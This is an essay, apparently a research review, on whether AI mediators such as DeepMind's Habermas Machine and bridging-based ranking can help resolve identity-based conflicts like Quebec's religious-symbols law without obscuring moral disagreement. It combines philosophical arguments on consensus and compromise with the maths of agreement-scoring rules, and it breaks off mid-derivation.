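# Can AI mediators help bridge identity-based conflicts without flattening moral disagreement?

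## What AI mediators do, and how a disagreement can be flattened

An AI mediator is a program that helps people who disagree reach an agreement, or at least talk to each other. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further on human feedback so that it can summarise, translate, draft and converse.

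Researchers have tried such programs on roommates with a grievance, British citizens debating public policy, Democrats and Republicans, and Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Roommates can trade a quiet evening for a clean kitchen, but people in conflict over who they are and what they hold sacred often have nothing comparable to trade. A program designed to find agreement between them may do so by leaving out what they disagree about.

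### Identity-based conflict

In an identity-based conflict, the disputed issue is tied to people's membership of a national, ethnic, religious or political group, so conceding feels like a loss of self or a betrayal. In 2019, for example, Quebec passed a law that bans many public servants, including public-school teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Supporters see the law as part of what makes Quebec a secular society. A Muslim teacher who wears a headscarf may see it as a demand to choose between her faith and her profession.

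The same teacher might quarrel with her school board over unpaid overtime. That dispute is about money, so the two sides can split the difference. She might also want smaller classes than the board does, which is an ordinary policy dispute. Evidence can change either side's mind, and she can give way on class size without giving up part of her identity. Splitting the difference over her headscarf, by having her wear it three days out of five, would probably satisfy nobody.

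In *Resolving Identity-Based Conflict In Nations, Organizations, and Communities*, Rothman traces such conflicts to the groups that give people meaning, safety and dignity. Olson and Rothman (2001) argue in *From Interests to Identities* that methods for dealing with resources or interests suit conflicts where only those are at stake, but often fail in conflicts over identity. These two kinds of conflict often overlap. The Quebec teacher's salary is at stake as well as her faith, and most ethnic conflicts are also about land, jobs or power.

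### Radical moral disagreement

*The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller description, listing seven features that distinguish the most stubborn moral disputes from ordinary ones. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the list for the design of CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot that presents its user with an opposing moral view. The table applies the seven features to the dispute over teachers' religious symbols.

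| Feature | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Incompatible views meet where people need a common rule | The headscarf is either legal in class or not, and having no law makes it legal |
| Intransigence | The disagreement survives good conditions for talking, and survives a decision | Passing the law does not change what opponents think of it |
| Intensity | The issue stirs strong feelings bound up with identity | Each side takes a proposed compromise as a threat |
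| Polarisation | Views drift towards two opposed poles | Doubts about a small cross on a necklace disappear into "for" or "against" |
| Censure | People try to shut the opposing view out of public debate | Each side calls the other's view illegitimate and refuses to share a platform |
| Social disruption | The dispute spreads beyond those it directly affects | Schools, courts and election campaigns take it up |
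| Contested epistemologies | People disagree about the facts and about whose evidence counts | Does a teacher's headscarf influence pupils, and who is competent to tell? |

Most of these features come in degrees, though collision is a partial exception, and a dispute need not show all of them. The topic alone doesn't make a disagreement radical. Lyreskog and colleagues cite the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break, and argue that even this question could become a radical disagreement in a society where it stood for a larger struggle over tradition or autonomy. They concede that this leaves the concept fuzzy.

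Hohnen-Ford and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that radical disagreements typically have no principled middle ground, because several coherent moral outlooks support opposite answers. Expecting convergence is therefore unrealistic and often inappropriate. The more cautious original account describes a drift towards two poles, and allows that time and changed circumstances may bring coexistence or even partial consensus. A mediator who steers people towards a middle ground is making a mistake if none exists, but may be helping if people have merely drifted away from one that many of them once found acceptable. Which of these is the case probably varies from dispute to dispute.

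Philosophers have asked whether moral disagreements this deep occur outside their own examples. *Does Deep Moral Disagreement Exist in Real Life?* (2023) finds the best instances in what peace researchers call intractable conflicts, which are long, destructive and resist every attempt at resolution, though not all of them contain a deep moral disagreement. People who work on such conflicts may overlook deep moral disagreement. Ramsbotham (2013) argues in *Is There a Theory of Radical Disagreement?* that the field of conflict resolution generally discounts radical disagreement as "positional or adversarial", meaning a stance people take for the sake of the contest.

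### Mediation, facilitation and caucus

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps those in conflict, with their consent, to develop agreements that all of them can accept. Consent may be partial at the start, and parties can withdraw it later. The mediator must also be impartial, which means treating everyone fairly and having no material interest in the outcome. The guidance distinguishes this from neutrality, because a mediator may uphold certain principles and should tell the parties which ones. That is hard to do when the mediator is an LLM, because its operator can hardly disclose a slant that nobody has measured. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that these models narrow the range of expression towards the norms of richer, English-speaking populations.

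*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes the usual sequence of mediation. The mediator explains the process and builds trust, the parties present their views, and the group then identifies the issues, generates and refines options, and closes with or without an agreement. Facilitation is looser. A facilitator supports the conversation, for instance by asking for clarification or drawing in quiet members, and need not aim for a settlement.

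In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, a study of 73 cases at two mediation centres, found that mediators were more likely to hold private sessions when the dispute had a history of escalation and the parties were openly hostile. These sessions discouraged direct hostility but encouraged indirect hostility. There was also evidence that they made people more flexible and helped them solve problems with the mediator, though not with each other.

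Much AI mediation is a pure form of caucus, in which the parties never meet. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, weigh the tradeoff: people may speak more frankly to a program than in front of opponents, but they lose the chance to build trust and empathy with one another. That loss may be tolerable for a committee that needs an agreed document, but building trust and empathy could be the main reason two communities that have to go on living side by side came to mediation.

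### The three jobs AI now does

AI mediators can draft group statements, which are meant to express what a divided group can jointly endorse. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes candidate statements from participants' opinions and revises the winning statement after participants criticise it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, an online voting platform, as grouping people by their votes and mapping their disagreement rather than reducing it to a single text.

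AI also helps people talk to each other. Some programs rephrase heated messages before the other side reads them, and others mediate the conversation. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, assigned disputants to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did. It also sent significantly more messages that suggested trade-offs, and there was weaker evidence that it helped people find deals in which both sides gain. Suggesting trade-offs is good practice in a dispute over interests, but it may be bad practice when someone holds a sacred value, which they refuse to trade for any material benefit, because survey experiments have found that offering money for such a value can harden opposition. Other programs prepare people before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human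 Negotiation* (2026), people whom an LLM had prepared for a conflict with a roommate rated their preparation about as highly as did people whom professional mediators had prepared.

The remaining job is standing in for the other side, which is appealing because people avoid their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) offered American partisans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and time spent reflecting on their own death. On average, the conversation seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death when the partner was human, and 5.06 minutes when the partner was a chatbot. The chatbot had only a short instruction to answer as a typical member of the other party. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot more information.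 It spoke to Japanese students on behalf of Chinese students in Japan, and drew on a discussion that Chinese students had had among themselves.

### Four outcomes that studies run together

Reports that an AI system "reduced division" can mean at least four things.

People can endorse a text without changing their minds because common ground, as Tessler and colleagues explain, consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Common ground can even be a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement is one kind of meta-consensus, which is agreement about what the disagreement is, which positions are legitimate, or how to decide, without agreement on the substance.

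In stance convergence, by contrast, people's own positions on the issue move towards one another. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue with 1,035 people against their most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. This is close to stance convergence but not strictly a measure of it, since nobody in the study was negotiating with a human opponent.

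People can feel warmer towards the other group without changing their positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Affective polarisation, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other, was about 5 points smaller when a chatbot from the other party agreed with participants than when one from their own party agreed. Their policy positions did not detectably shift, and nearly all the effects had gone at least four weeks later. The gap also shrank by about 3 points when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own side, so a smaller gap need not mean that people like their opponents better.

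The last outcome is behaviour. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that 67 per cent of people who had just talked with a chatbot from the other party chose a real conversation with a member of that party over the reflection on death, against 61 per cent of people who had chatted about cats and dogs. This was a real choice with a downside, but a small one made on the spot, and in a separate experiment most of the added warmth had faded within a week. Asking people what they are willing to do is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) assigned 658 White Americans to talk with a chatbot that presented Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as a separate group, or that talked about something unrelated. People were more willing to act on immigrants'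 behalf after the two kinds of conversation that stressed a shared American identity, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on what people did.

### Four ways to flatten a disagreement

Any of these outcomes can improve while the moral disagreement stays as large as before. That does no harm if everyone can see how much disagreement remains. Flattening means making the disagreement look smaller than it is, and it can happen in four ways.

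Vague wording is the easiest kind of flattening to produce. Both sides in Quebec could sign "Schools should respect everyone's convictions", and each would mean something the other rejects. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that any method that selects only for agreement may favour anodyne statements, because people from different camps agree more readily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Tessler and colleagues see a similar risk of "short, bland statements" if designers simply scale the Habermas Machine up to large groups and optimise for endorsement, although its statements were informative in small groups. Negotiators sometimes choose a vague phrase on purpose, and it does not flatten the disagreement for people who know it is vague.

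An AI mediator can flatten a disagreement by omitting dissent. It might summarise a hundred comments by writing that parents "want clear rules" and leave out the six who said they would take their children out of the school. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several LLMs on summarising public opinions and found that they tend to under-represent minority stances. Designers can counteract this tendency. For example, the Habermas Machine gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight after participants had criticised its first draft.

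A system can also pressure people to change their positions. Suppose the Quebec teacher has explained her objection to a chatbot four times, and on the fifth round she picks the middle of the scale just to finish. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired, deferring to an apparent authority or giving in to social influence. The score is the same in each case. A shift flattens disagreement when a weakened or merely reported position is mistaken for a considered one, but people also change their minds for good reasons. To tell the difference, researchers would at least need to ask people why they moved and check their positions again later.

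Finally, a system can blur group differences or grievances, as when a chatbot tells the teacher that "we are all Quebecers" and never mentions the job she cannot have. Jeboda and colleagues review evidence that a shared identity can improve attitudes but also weaken the majority's motivation to act against discrimination. The majority also tends to define what a typical member of the shared group is like. Minority members often prefer a dual identity, which includes both their own group and the shared one.

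AI stand-ins for absent groups carry a similar risk. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that LLMs playing members of a demographic group often reflect what outsiders think of the group, and that they ignore the differences within it. Some authors use "flattening" only for the second fault. Better source material does not necessarily prevent it. Hata and colleagues built their chatbot on what Chinese students had said, but its collective voice still made it hard for the Japanese students to see the individuals behind the group.

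Chatbots that blur the differences within a group can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, real Republicans scored 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15 on a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, while the chatbots representing them scored 3.08 and 4.58. The gap between the chatbots was more than three times the gap between the people. Democrats still ended up with more accurate beliefs about Republicans, because their initial guesses had been further off than the chatbot was.

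## Philosophical arguments for and against aiming at agreement

The purpose of mediation determines whether it matters that a text hides a disagreement. Some philosophers want people to agree on what is right, while others would settle for terms that let opposing sides coexist even though each thinks the other is wrong.

### Agreement that rests on reasons

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the best-known case for aiming at agreement, which starts from what people do when they argue. Someone who tells another person that a rule is right offers to back the claim with reasons, and so treats the listener as someone reasons could convince. Arguing in earnest therefore commits people to letting everyone the rule affects take part, letting anyone challenge anything, and giving weight only to the better argument. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1996), Habermas concludes that a norm is valid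 only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion.

This is a test of norms, and it doesn't predict that real discussions will end in agreement. Habermas distinguishes a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone, from a compromise, which each party may accept for its own reasons. He allows that many political conflicts over interests and values will end in a fair compromise or a majority vote.

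The philosopher Raymond Geuss doubts that all speakers share the commitments Habermas finds in argument. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Presuppositions* (2019), he grants that "we" all make presuppositions but asks exactly whom "we" includes. Habermas's standard answer is that people who argue against these commitments already rely on them. That answer works against a philosopher, but not against someone who declines to argue because they believe scripture has settled the matter. Habermas (1998) also concedes that a consensus reached in discussion does not lead directly to action.

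Habermas (2022) argues in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that public deliberation explains how citizens without a shared religion can still reach compromises, given an intuitive consensus on the constitution. That consensus more or less exists in Quebec, but it is missing in identity-based conflicts where two peoples dispute a border, or whether one of them should have a state at all. A mediator who follows Habermas would have to convey the parties' reasons to each other as well as their conclusions, and let the discussion end without agreement.

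The American philosopher John Rawls argues for a more limited kind of agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that free people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, because the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. He thinks only oppression could make them all share one doctrine. But they can look for principles of justice that each can endorse from within their own doctrine. Rawls calls agreement on such principles an overlapping consensus. For example, a Muslim may support freedom of conscience because he believes forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because she believes adults should run their own lives.

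Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, in which parties accept terms of coexistence without agreeing on the moral question between them. His example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side thought rulers should uphold the true faith, so toleration would last only until one side became strong enough to end it.

Jeremy Waldron objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion. Both sides in Quebec can appeal to freedom of conscience, one for the teacher and the other for her pupils. Rawls can reply that an overlapping consensus need only cover the constitution and basic justice, and that citizens can vote on the rest. Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, suspects that even this agreement would look more like a compromise. On her view, people in a divided society can share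 the aim of social peace, but they have to compromise on how they make decisions and what they decide.

A mediator can still use Rawls's idea by looking for a rule that both sides can support and leaving each side's reasons in its own words. Adding a shared justification to the draft ("because we all value dignity") may prevent an agreement the two sides could have reached without one.

### Conflicts that leave a loss

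Isaiah Berlin argues in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that searching for a complete solution is a mistake, because people pursue many real goods, some of these goods conflict, and no common scale measures them all. A world in which every good is fully realised is therefore impossible even in principle, and any settlement gives up something of value. For example, a school that shows no sign of religion cannot also let every teacher live her faith at work.

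In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argues that when two duties conflict, the one we don't act on can still bind us in some way. Conflicting duties therefore differ from conflicting factual beliefs, where learning that one is true shows that the other is false. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon may be sure that he acted for the best and still be right to feel regret, because his duty to his daughter was real. Part of that duty remains, and it may call for an apology or amends.

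A sceptic will answer that regret is a psychological fact and proves nothing about duties. Williams's argument rests on how we judge people, since we would think less of an Agamemnon who felt nothing, but a determined sceptic can still reject it. Berlin faced a different objection, that if goods can't be measured on a common scale, any choice between them is arbitrary. He replied that people can understand values they don't share, and can often see which value should give way in a particular case. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he recommends trade-offs, with avoiding extreme suffering as the first priority.

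Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, apply this tradition to chatbots. They read Berlin, Williams and the later Rawls as agreeing that deliberation should keep genuine conflicts of values visible. They also say a system should change its position only for reasons, such as new evidence or a value nobody had considered, and not because a user is insistent or displeased. For a mediator, Williams's argument implies that if the headscarf ban stands, the agreed text should state what the teacher has lost rather than falsely claim that it "addresses everyone's concerns."

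### Accepting terms without changing one's mind

A party can accept terms and still think they are wrong. Zanetti gives the example of two parties who want policies A and B and settle on C. If they have reached a consensus, both have changed their minds and now think C is best. In a compromise, each still prefers its own policy and supports C only because the other side continues to demand something else. A mediator could therefore ask each side in private what it would want if the other dropped its demand. Someone who would still choose A has compromised, and nobody should report her as persuaded.

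Many compromises raise no moral difficulty. If one party wants an opera house and the other a sports stadium, they can build a small theatre and a football ground. Zanetti's example of a moral compromise is German abortion law, which makes abortion in the first three months illegal but exempts it from punishment. Liberals accept a time limit and compulsory counselling that aims to protect life, while conservatives give up a categorical ban. Zanetti thinks conservatives concede more, since for them it is a question of life and death.

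Some German jurists call the law inconsistent. They argue that if an embryo has human dignity, and the constitution makes human dignity inviolable, the state cannot let anyone kill it. But the inconsistency also keeps the disagreement visible, because "illegal" expresses one side's conviction and "exempt from punishment" makes room for the other's. A program told to produce a clear and coherent text might remove the inconsistency, which would require deciding which side was right.

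It is puzzling how morality could give anyone a reason to do what they believe is morally wrong. Zanetti answers that people can hold a conviction about abortion and also believe that living in peace with those who disagree matters more than enforcing that conviction. She grants that this second belief, which both sides share, brings moral compromise close to consensus. But both sides keep their views on abortion and regret that they could not get what they think best.

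For Zanetti, a moral compromise must also be free of coercion and not purely strategic. A slave who agrees to work an extra day to escape more beatings has not compromised. A referee of her article objected that the threat of conflict lies behind every compromise. Zanetti accepted the point and relied instead on the parties' motives, while admitting that nobody can establish these empirically. This is a serious problem for an AI mediator that has only what people type, because someone who concedes out of fear can write exactly the same words as someone who concedes willingly.

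### Peace without moral agreement

John Gray defends the modus vivendi that Rawls thought second-rate. *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) starts from Berlin's claim that human goods conflict and that no single ranking of them binds everyone. Gray infers that no one set of principles, not even a liberal one, can be right for every society. But people with very different ways of life nearly all have interests that war damages, so they have reason to want common institutions in which they can keep negotiating, even if they never agree about the good.

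If no value outranks the rest, it is unclear why peace should come first. Gray denies that it always does, and claims only that most people have reason to seek it, given what they already care about. He also rules out some kinds of peace, because he thinks a legitimate regime today must, among other things, uphold the rule of law, let citizens remove their government without violence, meet basic needs and protect minorities from disadvantage. Critics can fairly ask whether these conditions bring back much of the liberalism that Gray rejected.

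Rawls's worry about stability is harder to dismiss, since a truce between equals may collapse when one of them grows stronger. But Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could develop into agreement on a constitution as people came to value institutions that worked. Zanetti distinguishes two attitudes that the term "modus vivendi" tends to cover. Some parties sign while waiting for a chance to take more, and others sign because they want to keep cooperating despite the disagreement. Both kinds of party can sign the same text, so it is hard to tell from the wording how long an agreement will last.

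A mediator who followed Gray would write down what each side will do and leave out their reasons. For the Quebec school, the agreement might be a rule about who may wear what, with a date for reviewing it and no preamble about secularism or faith.

### Keeping the conflict but changing its form

Chantal Mouffe thinks that a society without deep political conflict is neither possible nor desirable. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every political "we" needs a "they", so any consensus leaves someone out. Presenting a consensus as simply rational hides this exclusion, and people who find no legitimate outlet for their opposition may turn to extremists. Mouffe therefore thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

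Adversaries need some common ground, which for Mouffe is a commitment to liberty and equality, though they continue to dispute what these mean. Her critics object that this reintroduces consensus, and she accepts the word, speaking of a "conflictual consensus". She says much less about how to reach it when one people denies that the other belongs in the country, which is a problem for mediators. They can still use her standard, by which a mediator succeeds if each side comes to treat the other's case as one it may lawfully press, even if neither changes its position on the issue.

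In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens owe each other reasons that the other side could accept. On some questions, decent people will offer such reasons and still disagree. Gutmann and Thompson think they should then practise an economy of moral disagreement, which means defending a position on the grounds that reject as little as possible of what opponents believe. For example, a supporter of the Quebec law could argue that pupils cannot walk away from their teacher, instead of arguing that Islam oppresses women. The teacher would still oppose the law, but she would not have to answer the claim that her religion oppresses women.

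Stanley Fish objects in *Mutual Respect as a Device of Exclusion* (1999) that such rules of respect are not neutral, because they disqualify in advance anyone whose beliefs don't fit the liberal idea of an acceptable reason. Gutmann and Thompson reply that their principles are provisional, and that citizens can challenge them too during deliberation. This reply helps only people who are willing to make their challenge in the approved form. The advice also carries a risk for AI systems that rephrase messages. If a speaker really objects to Islam, a program that substitutes the argument about pupils makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. It could instead offer her the milder argument and ask whether she holds it.

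In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer try to show that pluralists and defenders of consensus want compatible things. They distinguish agreement on an outcome from three kinds of meta-consensus. People can accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, accept that their opponents' factual beliefs are credible, or agree on which options to choose from and how those options are structured.

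The structure of the options matters because majority voting has a well-known problem. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three possible laws on religious symbols: a full ban for teachers, police and judges; a partial ban for only police and judges; and no ban.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secularists | Full ban | Partial ban | No ban |
| Moderates | Partial ban | No ban | Full ban |
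| Egalitarians | No ban | Full ban | Partial ban |

Two groups out of three prefer a full ban to a partial one, two prefer a partial ban to none, and two prefer no ban to a full one. Whichever law passes, a majority would rather have another. Suppose all three groups come to place the options on a line from strict to lenient, and each prefers the law closer to its first choice. The egalitarians then move the partial ban from last to second. It now beats each of the other options by two groups to one, although no group's first choice has changed.

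This result is attractive for a mediator, but the egalitarians may have meant their original ranking. They might think that if the state is going to restrict religious dress, it should at least treat all its employees alike. A mediator who talks them into the tidier ranking makes the vote work but removes a moral position from the discussion.

Identity-based conflicts create another difficulty because a party may refuse to accept the other side's claim as legitimate. A mediator that starts by asking for this acceptance is asking for the largest concession first. Since parties can reach the three kinds of meta-consensus separately, a mediator could begin with the facts or the list of options and address legitimacy later or not at all.

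### Compromises that nobody should make

A mediator who protects every deeply held commitment will eventually protect a monstrous one. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit generally favours compromise, and thinks people should often accept a peace that falls short of justice. But he argues that they must refuse rotten compromises, whatever the consequences. These are agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the clauses in the United States Constitution that accommodated slavery.

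Critics can object that an absolute ban can lead to deaths. If the northern states had refused those clauses, the southern ones might have stayed out of the union and kept their slaves anyway. Margalit answers that regimes of this kind attack the idea of a shared humanity, on which morality depends, so they cannot be weighed like other evils. Someone who counts only consequences will not accept this. But Margalit forbids only a narrow class of compromises and judges all others case by case.

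Expelling another people would take cruelty and humiliation on a large scale. A mediator need not include a demand for expulsion in the terms, and should certainly not treat it as one end of a range. A program that looked for the midpoint between expelling everyone and expelling nobody would propose expelling half. Under the United Nations' mediation guidance, mediators similarly cannot endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes.

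A mediator can refuse to accommodate the demand and still record it. The people it threatens need to know that their neighbours hold it, and a summary that omitted it would flatten the conflict dangerously. The demand may also come from an attachment to a city or a shrine, which the mediator can take seriously separately from the demand.

Margalit's test is less helpful for ordinary injustice. The Quebec teacher may find the ban humiliating, but a dress code for public employees is far from a regime of systematic cruelty, so a mediator has no grounds to rule out her opponents' position. People who accept Margalit's definition could disagree about a harder case, such as a peace treaty that ends a war but leaves refugees from an earlier expulsion without a right of return.

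### Does the Habermas Machine betray Habermas?

Google DeepMind named its statement-writing system after Habermas without asking him. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, attribute to him the view that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. A post on a blog about Habermas and Rawls, *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), objects that the book they cite does not say this. In that book, Habermas says that people who argue have to suppose they could in principle agree if they could argue openly enough and for long enough. Habermas complained to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). DeepMind replied that it did not intend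 to use his name for any future project or service.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), makes the fullest case against the machine. In Habermas's theory, people must be open to agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position is not really arguing. But they need not reach agreement, and whatever they decide stays open to challenge. The machine, by contrast, always ends with a winning statement, and people's approval is the measure of its success. Its users write and vote alone, so they never defend their views to one another. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design rules out finding that two positions are irreconcilable.

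The system's developers had already replied to part of this in their original paper. They say that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that users may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, "reflecting a form of 'settled disagreement'", without agreeing with everything in it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues add that such a statement could set the agenda for a later discussion. They describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise or reject. If so, the text that the procedure has to produce doesn't have to announce an agreement.

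The reply is right that people could endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement, but it gives little reason to think they did so in the experiments. The endorsement score was based on the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone who thinks a statement describes the dispute fairly but rejects half of what it says has no good way to answer that question. Outside raters also found the machine's statements no fairer as summaries than those of human mediators, yet participants endorsed the machine's more strongly, so something other than a fairer record probably explains their preference.

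Habermas's own standard depends on why people agree. The machine takes in written criticisms, which can contain reasons, and participants preferred the statements it revised in response. But it chooses between drafts by predicting how each person would rank them, and a prediction that someone will like a statement is not a reason for her to accept it. The MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise the related concern that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design and take it to be objective. Sætra, in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other better.

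Habermas's test of a valid norm is whether people could agree to it, so the charge of betrayal is too strong if it means that he had no use for agreement. The charge is fair if it means that a high endorsement score cannot show that a norm passes this test. Researchers could learn more by replacing the single endorsement question with two, asking whether the statement describes the disagreement fairly and whether the person accepts what it proposes.

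## What a system selects when it maximises agreement

An LLM can write dozens of candidate statements in seconds, so an AI mediator needs a rule for choosing among them. Most rules score each statement by people's real or predicted approval, and the system picks the highest-scoring one. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite statements from the same votes.

### Average approval and the least satisfied person

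The simplest score is average approval. Let a(s, G) be the share of group G that approves of statement s, and let group A make up a share w of the population and group B the rest. Then

average(s) = w × a(s, A) + (1 − w) × a(s, B)

Every person counts equally, so a large group counts for more than a small one.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine with a more flexible score. One model wrote candidate statements, and another predicted how strongly each of the n people in a group would agree with each one. If those predictions are u₁ to uₙ, the group's welfare is

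W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much extra weight dissatisfied people get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) replaces it. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest prediction, so only the least satisfied person counts. Suppose four people rate one statement 7 out of 7 and a fifth rates it 1, while all five rate another statement 5. The first statement has the higher average (5.8 against 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (5 against 4.7) and the higher minimum (5 against 1).

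The formula assumes that one person's rating of 5 means the same as another's. Tessler and colleagues call this assumption questionable and warn that people might gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement.

Bakker and colleagues compared different values of α and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. But their system was choosing among 16 drafts based on the same few opinions, and they had removed questions that seemed likely to elicit extremist views. In about half the rounds, all the participants started on the same side. The choice of rule probably matters more when one group strongly likes some of the drafts and another strongly dislikes them.

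### Approval across groups

Max-min agreement protects groups instead of individuals. A statement's score equals its rate of agreement in the group that likes it least:

max-min(s) = min{a(s, A), a(s, B)}

This is the simplest kind of bridging-based ranking, which ranks statements by how widely people approve of them across groups that usually disagree. A group's size makes no difference, but someone has to decide which groups count. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* points out that when people are divided by age, gender and religiosity as well as by nationality, a statement that bridges the main divide can fail because of one small subgroup. The software may have wrongly predicted that subgroup's low agreement.

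Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social media platform X, instead learns the main divide from people's votes. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the system, describes a model that estimates the vote of person p on statement s as

v(s, p) ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is the overall tendency of votes to be favourable, iₚ is the voter's leniency, and iₛ is the statement's general appeal. The factors fₚ and fₛ place the voter and the statement on a line that runs across the main divide. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, their product is positive when they are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The product therefore accounts for approval that comes from taking sides, and iₛ measures the approval that remains. In the 2022 version, a note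 counted as helpful if its iₛ was at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower.

The project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders kept statements that did well on either max-min agreement or a version of the Community Notes score. The project asked people whether they agreed with a statement, whereas Community Notes on X asks whether a note is helpful. People can find a note helpful even if they dislike what it says.

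Ranked-choice aggregation uses only the order in which people rank the statements, so nobody gains by exaggerating the strength of a preference. The Habermas Machine uses a version called the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does because the victories form a cycle, as with the three laws on religious symbols, the method looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. The winner is a statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

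*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method is majoritarian, since even a slight majority can override a minority. In its example, a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority, and the method selects the insult if a slight majority prefers it.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, two peoples dispute a holy site. Group A makes up 80 per cent of the population and group B 20 per cent. The last column gives a simplified Community Notes score, which counts approval as 1 and disapproval as −1, places A's members at +1 on the dividing line and B's at −1, and ignores differences in raters' leniency. A statement's general appeal is then the midpoint between the two groups' average votes.

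| Statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Average approval | Max-min agreement | Simplified Community Notes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety for all | 96% | 94% | 95.6% | 94% | 0.90 |
| Both peoples have national rights | 85% | 80% | 84.0% | 80% | 0.65 |
| A alone governs the holy site | 95% | 4% | 76.8% | 4% | −0.01 |
| Shared custody of the site with mutual veto | 62% | 58% | 61.2% | 58% | 0.20 |

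Sole rule by A scores well above shared custody on average approval, although almost everyone in B rejects it. The other two scores put shared custody higher. Ranked choice, like average approval, would put sole rule higher if more than five-eighths of A preferred it to shared custody, because those people alone would be a majority of the population.

"Safety for all" ranks first on all three scores. It is also the vaguest of the four statements, so both sides could sign it and still fight over the site.

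### Why vague statements tend to win

The vaguest statement does not win only because of the numbers in this example. Suppose people approve of a statement only if they accept everything it commits them to. Now add a further commitment c to a statement s. Anyone who approves of the longer statement also approves of the shorter one, so for every group G

a(s and c, G) ≤ a(s, G)

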